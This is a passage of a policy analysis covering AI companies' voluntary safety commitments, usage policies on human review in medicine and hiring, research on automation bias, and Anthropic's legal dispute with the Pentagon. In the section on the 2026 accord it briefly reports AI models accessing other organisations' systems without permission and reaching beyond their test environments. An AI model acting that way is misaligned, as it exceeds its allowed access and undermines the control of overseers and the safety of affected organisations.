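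A better test would score the same companies before and after July 2023, along with developers that never signed. If the signatories' scores rose by 20 points and the others' by 15, the commitments would plausibly account for about five points. Even then, companies that expected to improve anyway might have been the most willing to sign.

Some evidence suggests that the commitments had an effect. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month that they promised to establish or join such a body. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models so that it could assess the risks. The timing suggests that the White House helped to bring about at least the forum, though the companies may have planned it already. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several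 people said that voluntary commitments were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. This is a reasonable defence of voluntary commitments as a first step, but it weakens the longer legislation takes to follow.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. They included all seven of the first White House signatories, along with xAI and companies based outside the United States, such as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Each company promised to publish a frontier framework that sets thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

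Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, counted 12 companies with one in March 2025, shortly after the deadline, and ten of them were among the 16 that had signed in Seoul. The other six signatories had apparently not published one, which was the easiest part of the promise. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and can revise the framework if a valuable model comes close to the threshold. Wang and colleagues did not score the Seoul commitments, and a count of published documents is weak evidence that companies kept them.

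### The accord of September 2026

The White House obtained its next set of promises after several embarrassing disclosures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. The 2023 commitments already included testing the effects of tool use.

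Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. The other 11 companies that made those commitments, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord.

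Its text fits on about a page. It begins from the view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is much the same position that Huang had taken with the King at Dumfries House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four points, under which each company is to:

- set up robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
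- empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The promise about hacking is weaker than it looks, because the companies promised only to set up controls meant to stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways. A single break-in could show that a model had done so, but a developer whose model broke into a hospital's network could still answer that it had robust controls and that they failed on this occasion.

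The outside audit is the main advance on the 2023 commitments, but its value depends on what the auditor examines. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off after a model has made 100 unauthorised attempts to reach the internet. An auditor could confirm that the alarm works as intended even though the first 99 attempts would go unnoticed. A useful audit would also assess whether the threshold of 100 was sensible. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves.

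The value of the board committee will vary by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who seriously obstruct him may not keep their seats. Still, a committee that receives an auditor's written warning will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, though they rarely win. Any money recovered would go to the company, not to an injured patient.

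The accord covers less of high-consequence use than the 2023 commitments did. Its four points do not mention bias or human approval of decisions. They also do not require public reports, so an auditor's findings could be shared with the board alone. If a model recommends sending home a woman with a bleed in her brain, the error involves neither hacking nor a chemical threat, and an auditor could examine every control in the accord without looking at medical errors of this kind.

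The accord does meet one of Wang and colleagues' recommendations, that commitments should fit the role of the company making them. They had complained that the 2023 commitments were the same for frontier developers and for companies that hardly developed models. The accord concentrates on companies that train and deploy frontier models. Wang and colleagues had also asked for precise goals and for evidence that the public could check, and the accord is hardly better than the 2023 commitments on both points.

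Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies said in the text that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them, and conceded that it might eventually make sense to put them into law. No official can enforce the accord the way an attorney general can enforce a state law that requires an audit.

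### Deadlines since the signing

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it was to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force.

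Members of the task force met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that came out of the meeting. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance. The commitment on board committees has the weakest wording, because a company that failed to hold the meeting could still claim to have kept it.

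These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. On 1 January, a journalist can ask a company which auditor it has hired. If the company falsely claims in public to have an independent auditor, that claim is probably specific enough for a consumer-protection case. But a company that admits it is late faces no stated penalty.

The companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls being audited. This may be sensible if the auditors help to write demanding standards, but it could also leave an auditor in January with little to measure against except the company's own description of its controls. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the signatories stressed the need to develop standards for auditing and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's members are AI developers, so the audited companies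 would have a large say in what counts as passing.

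## Usage policies for medicine, law, hiring and other sensitive decisions

At least four of the six signatories to the White House accord address human approval, bias or both in their usage policies for customers, although the accord itself covers neither. These policies name fields such as medicine and hiring. Because they are contract terms, they are more binding than the principles and commitments described so far, but they mainly bind the customer.

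### What five developers require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* came out in April 2025. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3 covers a model that anyone can download.

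| Developer | Fields covered | Human review | Who may review | Telling the person affected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twelve examples, including medicine, law, employment, housing, credit, insurance and migration | Required for high-stakes actions | No general rule, but a licensed professional must be involved in tailored advice that needs a licence | No duty | Bans on social scoring and on profiling people by personal traits |
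| Anthropic | Eleven areas, including medicine, access to healthcare, law, employment, housing, credit and public benefits | Required before advice reaches a person or a decision takes effect, except for some favourable decisions | Someone with training or experience in the field, any licence the law requires, and authority to change the output | Required | Ban on discriminatory practices based on protected attributes |
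| Google | Seven examples: employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare | "Human supervision" of automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights | No rule | No duty | Bans on hate speech and on violating others' rights |
| Microsoft | Any use that may seriously affect someone's legal or financial position, opportunities, human rights or health | "Appropriate human oversight" | No rule | Customers must not let users think that a person made an AI decision | Ban on social scoring or profiling that leads to discriminatory treatment |
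| Meta | Employment, credit, housing and essential services; professions such as medicine and law | No duty | No rule, but a ban on unlicensed professional practice | Customers must disclose known dangers to users | Ban on discrimination in employment, credit, housing and essential services |

As written, Anthropic's rules are the strictest. Suppose the hospital that refused a 78-year-old man a heart valve after a six-second review had used software built on Claude, Anthropic's model. The cardiologist would count as a qualified reviewer, but she would have to review the recommendation "meaningfully" and be free to change it. The hospital would also have to tell the man clearly that it had used AI, which he might never have found out under the Dumfries House Principles. But Anthropic does not define a meaningful review, so the hospital could still argue that six seconds was enough.

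The other developers leave more room for weak human oversight. A manager who watches a dashboard and can stop a refusal is a human on the loop, and this arguably meets Google's requirement for "human supervision". OpenAI's "human review" sounds more like a human in the loop, but hiring needs no licence, so an office assistant could approve the rejection of 500 job applicants. OpenAI's consumer terms are stricter than its usage policy on this point, and forbid using output about a person to make important decisions about them, including employment and medical decisions. A manager who pastes a CV into her own ChatGPT account and asks whether to hire the applicant breaks those terms even if she checks the answer carefully.

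Anthropic's requirements also do not apply to internal summaries and analysis that feed into a decision without being the final recommendation. A hospital could therefore have Claude condense the man's 200-page record into one page for the cardiologist. If the summary left out that he walks five miles a day, she might refuse the operation on what she took to be her own judgement, and Anthropic's policy would not require the hospital to tell him about the AI.

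Anthropic also lets customers skip review for some decisions that wholly favour the person affected, such as paying an insurance claim. This is sensible because reviewing approvals would mostly delay help. But a reviewer who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the software approves one group more readily than another.

Anthropic accepts a human on the loop for equipment that acts without a person's approval, such as a pump that adjusts a patient's drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the pump and stop it, and something other than the model must enforce the maximum dose. This is closer to aviation practice than any of the rules on advice, because the patient's safety does not depend entirely on a reviewer paying attention.

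None of the five developers sets a maximum gap in error rates between groups or requires customers to measure one. Anthropic's ban on discriminatory practices would clearly cover a lender that used Claude to reject people because of their race, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a lender whose software unintentionally makes wrongful rejections twice as often for one group as for another.

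Google's general policy, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, has become less specific about bias. Before December 2024, it barred content that may have unfair or adverse impacts on people, particularly impacts related to protected characteristics. The current text has no such clause, although unlawful discrimination would still break its rules on obeying the law and respecting others' rights. Google kept the clause in the *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers its medical models.

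### How the duty reaches the patient

The duty to review a decision usually passes through several contracts. For example, a start-up buys access to a developer's model, accepts the usage policy, and builds software that recommends heart operations. It sells the software to a hospital, ideally under terms that repeat the developer's rules. The hospital then has to find a cardiologist and give her time to do the reviews, which the developer requires but does not pay for.

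Each company in the chain also has a reason to pass the risk on. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the British law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a business may breach Anthropic's policy because of what its users do, and suggests that the business check whether its own terms cover this. After OpenAI's 2025 update, the American firm Baker Donelson advised companies to require that a licensed professional oversee all professional recommendations.

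A patient is not a party to these contracts. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, is between OpenAI and the organisation that buys the service. In England, a third party can enforce a contract term that was meant to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend the third party to enforce it, and commercial contracts commonly exclude such claims. American courts apply a broadly similar test of whether the parties intended to benefit the third party. Anthropic writes that its high-risk requirements are meant to protect individuals. This would help a patient's claim a little, but an express exclusion would probably defeat it.

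The policy may be more useful to him as evidence. If he sues the hospital for negligence, he can point out that it agreed to a qualified review and did not provide one. The policy also helps the developer, which can argue that it told the hospital what to do. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI's rules on professional advice as part of the company's effort to protect itself from liability. The October 2025 update mostly changed the wording of those rules, and ChatGPT kept drafting contracts on request, although some lawyers had read the update as a ban on legal advice.

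### What developers can detect

A developer that hosts its own model can examine customers' inputs and the model's outputs. Anthropic monitors use and may warn customers, slow their access or end it. According to Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse. The page's examples of misuse include fraud, dangerous or illegal content, and attempts to get around safety protections, all of which can leave traces in the text.

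A missing review usually leaves no such trace, because reviews take place in the hospital after the model has answered. Only the hospital's records would show whether the review happened, and none of the policies gives the developer a routine right to inspect them.

AI developers used to ask customers for more information in advance. Until late 2022, OpenAI required customers to register their applications and get approval before launch. It dropped approval in October and registration in November, and relied on monitoring instead. Microsoft's earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* limited customers to the use they had described when they applied. With registration, an AI developer would at least know which customers make decisions about patients, though it would have no proof that a doctor reviews each refusal. OpenAI's 2026 policy brings back prior approval for police and national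 security work, and for companies that resell direct access to its models, but not for hospitals or employers.

Cutting off access is also a poorly targeted penalty in medicine. If a developer suspends the start-up, every hospital that uses the start-up's software loses it on the same day, including those that review cases properly, so the developer may reasonably hesitate.

Developers publish more about malicious users than about careless ones. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) points to a threat report and to misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not promise in their policies to publish how many customers they have penalised for making high-stakes decisions without a reviewer. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies enforce the rule requiring one.

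Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken these terms further. A hospital that runs Llama on its own computers sends nothing to Meta, so Meta cannot monitor its use or cut it off. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, but someone has to notice one first, and Meta might then have to go to court to stop it. Google has the same difficulty with several of its medical models, which hospitals can also download. Some other developers release their weights under licences that do not restrict use.

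### How the rules change

Developers rewrite these policies often. OpenAI's public list of changes has 14 entries from February 2021 to October 2026. Microsoft makes customers responsible for following the latest version of its code of conduct.

Some of the rewrites have strengthened protection. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) required human review for "high-stakes decisions", and the 2026 version also covers actions, transactions and submissions. The wider scope matters for agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). An agent that files a patient's insurance appeal with the wrong diagnosis may not have decided anything, but she can still lose the treatment as a result.

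Anthropic has both narrowed and expanded its requirements for high-risk uses. It first set extra requirements for uses that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance. In 2025, it specified that the requirements applied only when output reached consumers, not in dealings between businesses. A bank that used Claude internally to refuse a loan could have argued that it was exempt because the applicant never saw any output. The 2026 text drops that limit and lists credit decisions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that journalism is no longer on the list.

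Anthropic attributes its yearly updates to changes in what its models can do and to customer feedback. Its 2025 announcement also mentions work with outside policymakers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes asking patients, tenants or job applicants for feedback on the rules. Customers have to pay for the reviewers, so their feedback probably favours narrower requirements. By contrast, a regulator such as the FAA normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone and respond to the important ones.

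### Green's case against relying on human review

Even a perfectly enforced duty of human review would protect patients only if reviewers caught mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argued that they mostly do not. It examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned decisions made solely by machine, others stressed that officials had the final word, and the more demanding ones required meaningful oversight.

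Green reviewed research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that they are bad at judging its quality. They accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones, and their changes can add racial bias. He then argued that a rule requiring human oversight does harm of its own, because it reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result.

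The second step depends on what would have happened without the rule. Suppose the heart-valve software wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 patients, and doctors catch 10% of those errors. If the hospital would have used the software anyway, their review prevents five wrong refusals. But if the hospital chose this software only because doctors would be checking it, and would otherwise have insisted on software that makes only ten such errors, the doctors would have to catch 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%, to leave patients no worse off.

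Green wanted government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. His argument applies at least as well to developers' usage policies, because a developer can require review by a doctor it will never meet and whose working conditions it does not control, while a government agency answers to voters for the system it chooses.

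### Experiments with wrong advice

Recent experiments broadly support Green's view that reviewers miss errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken an AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Doctors with the ordinary recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

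Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. But every doctor had some AI advice, so we can't tell from the trial whether wrong advice made them less accurate than they would have been without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues had already tested this with 457 American clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this loss.

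An experiment on hiring and lending had a similar result. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated by gender as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

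*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates. Participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral system. When the system favoured one racial group, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers, and experienced recruiters with their jobs at stake might be more careful.

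### When review has helped

The best evidence for human review comes from a technical fault in a risk-scoring tool used by a child-protection hotline. Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the tool's scores to help them decide which reports to investigate. The fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the score's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

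The staff had information that the tool did not use, from what the caller said and from their own reading of the family's records. They may also have reduced bias. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points in the workers' actual decisions. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate, but the workers clearly did more than approve the tool's results.

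Independent information probably explains much of the difference between the hotline and the experiments. A cardiologist who has examined the man can notice that the software's estimate of his fitness is too low, but one who sees only the software's summary has little to compare it with. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a related pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. So a reviewer with no extra information may contribute less to accuracy as models improve.

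Asking the reviewer to record an opinion before she sees the recommendation also makes her more independent, but it can make her less likely to accept correct advice. In *Who Goes First?*, an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded an opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

Reviewers need time to check AI advice, but the evidence that more time prevents automation bias is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had over twelve minutes per case and still followed bad advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them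 to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The cardiologist might still not question the software if she had fifteen minutes instead of six seconds.

Reviewers seem to need the authority to refuse in practice as well as on paper. The hotline staff could overrule the score and did. The bankers and recruiters could also reject the advice, but were unsure when to do so. A cardiologist might have full authority under Anthropic's policy and still approve nearly everything if her manager asks her to explain only her disagreements.

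A hospital could test its reviewers by mixing 100 recommendations it knows are wrong into the cardiologist's list, with a safeguard to stop any of them from reaching a patient, and counting how many she rejects. If she caught 30, the hospital would know that review at its current pace misses about 70% of such errors. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary luggage. None of the five developers requires a test like this.

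## Weapons and surveillance: Anthropic, its rivals and the Pentagon

Unlike a hospital, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, can do more than negotiate or buy a different product when it dislikes a developer's usage policy. In 2026 it told Anthropic to give up two limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and barred contractors from using Claude in defence work. By then Google, OpenAI and Meta had already relaxed their own rules on military use.

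### Promises that changed

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract. In June it published principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google kept the right to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

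This promise was unusually precise, so a journalist who found Google engineers building a missile guidance system could have shown that the company had broken it. But Google could withdraw it without anyone's consent, and in February 2025 it deleted the whole list. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika explained that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for international law, so a lawful weapon would not necessarily break them.

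OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It said it wanted to allow work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old wording arguably barred an officer from using ChatGPT even to plan food deliveries to an army base. By December 2024, OpenAI had gone well beyond such uses and agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

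Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama but in November 2024 made an exception for US national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older version of Llama. Meta called that use unauthorised but had no way to stop it.

A company may have good reasons to reconsider such a promise, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed many people's minds about working on weapons. But all three companies could change their promises unilaterally and without legal penalty, so the promises only showed what the companies intended at the time.

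### The $200 million contract and the demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic also relaxed its rules for the Pentagon but kept two of them. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer.

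Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed more than its terms for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people by itself. They did not prohibit Claude from helping an officer decide whom to attack, as long as the officer made the decision, but automation bias is as much of a danger in that use as it is in a hospital.

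Anthropic had very little power to enforce either exclusion. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If an agency had used Claude to read millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would have found out only through a partner or a leak. It could then have complained, gone to court or declined to supply the next model.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

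Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He based this on the company's training and testing of its models, but Lin describes no measured failure rate to support it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare Claude's reliability with a human soldier's, or with any threshold Anthropic would have accepted.

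He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can often buy people's location and browsing records without a warrant. If an analyst needs a week to piece together one person's life from such records, a thousand analysts would need about 19 years to do the same for a million people. The time required protects most people's privacy in practice, even though the law doesn't. A model that does the work in minutes removes that protection, and every step may still be lawful.

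Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to either exclusion. An Anthropic executive also asked a Pentagon supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic entered into the court record press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

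Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that made boots for the army from using Claude for its payroll. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

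On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company learned of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI relies on the department's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

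The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials have long explained that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon, the target and the setting. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, or even to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in every case. Suppose a commander sends 50 drones to destroy rocket launchers in an area ten kilometres square over the next two hours. If a drone's software mistakes a farmer's tractor for a launcher, the directive does not require anyone to check the image before the drone fires. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the commander exercised appropriate judgement because she decided what the drones could attack, where and for how long. Anthropic's exclusion would rule out using Claude to choose those targets. The Dumfries House principle that decisions to kill must remain human probably would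 too.

Still, the directive is closer to a regulated safety standard than most developers' principles are. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy, and must train the people who use them. Designers must ensure that a weapon finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or requests further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

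However, the directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks. The officials who approve a weapon work for the department that wants it, and the deputy secretary can waive their review if the military need is urgent. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator watches, do not need this review. The directive is also internal policy, so a secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. The family of someone killed in a mistaken attack could not sue under it.

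### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI published extracts from its agreement on 28 February 2026 and announced changes to it a few days later, after heavy public criticism. Google has not published its contract, but The Information reported some of its terms in April.

| Question | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What about autonomous weapons? | No use in lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "should not" serve them without appropriate human oversight and control |
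| What about surveillance? | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law | The model "should not" serve domestic mass surveillance, though the condition on human oversight may apply here too |
| Whose interpretation matters most day to day? | Neither side's, since the limit does not depend on what the law allows | The government's, since most limits depend on law and Pentagon policy | The government's, since Google has no veto over lawful operations |
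| What if the law becomes more permissive? | The exclusions stay | OpenAI says that today's rules still apply | The reported terms do not prevent wider use |

OpenAI's term on weapons probably rules out very few uses. It applies only where some other rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 instead requires appropriate human judgement. The commander with 50 drones might comply with the directive, and OpenAI's term would then not stop her from using the company's models.

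OpenAI's revised term on surveillance is stronger. It prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans with data an agency has bought, which is close to the use that worried Amodei. But it prohibits only intentional surveillance, so an agency that collected the messages of 100,000 Americans while studying those of a foreign group could argue that it had not set out to monitor the Americans.

The two companies also differ on what happens if the law changes. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later secretary could not widen the permitted uses by rewriting the directive. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing gives the directive's date, but the sentence on human control refers to whatever law, regulation or department policy requires. A government lawyer could argue that this means the policy in force at the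 time of use. This argument would not arise under Anthropic's terms, because an act of Congress that legalised mass surveillance would not change the meaning of "mass surveillance of Americans".

OpenAI has better means of noticing a breach than Anthropic had. It runs its models in the cloud instead of handing them over, controls its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearance. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater", but he runs a competitor that had lost the Pentagon as a customer hours earlier. A weak limit that a company can monitor might protect people better than a strict one that it can't, though outsiders cannot check how OpenAI uses these powers.

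According to The Information, Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work before Anthropic's deadline passed. So Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. The case before Lin in San Francisco concerned Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement, and the designation under Section 3252, a defence procurement law that Congress passed in 2010. On 26 March Lin suspended all three, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

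Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this covers hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped a required step, since nothing in the record showed he had considered less drastic measures.

The government based its case for the designation on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. The government later gave up this claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model after the Pentagon installs it. Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, partly because nobody had shown the company the memo before the designation. She thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake.

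Lin's finding on free speech was the most damaging to the government. She concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and would not have taken these measures over the contract alone. Anthropic's exclusions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon's own investigators granted the company Top Secret clearance. The memo said the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

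Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. She found this inconsistent with a real fear of the company. This part of her reasoning is weaker, because a product can be both essential and risky. An air force that depends on one fuel supplier, for example, is in danger if that supplier might refuse to deliver. But Michael's memo warned of sabotage and backdoors, and Lin found no evidence of either.

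Even so, Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She accepted that it could choose any supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. If Hegseth had only ended the contract, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September, they ruled two to one for the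 Pentagon.

FASCSA defines risk more broadly than Section 3252. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the definition covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. RedState quotes him as calling this a "certainty", not just a risk.

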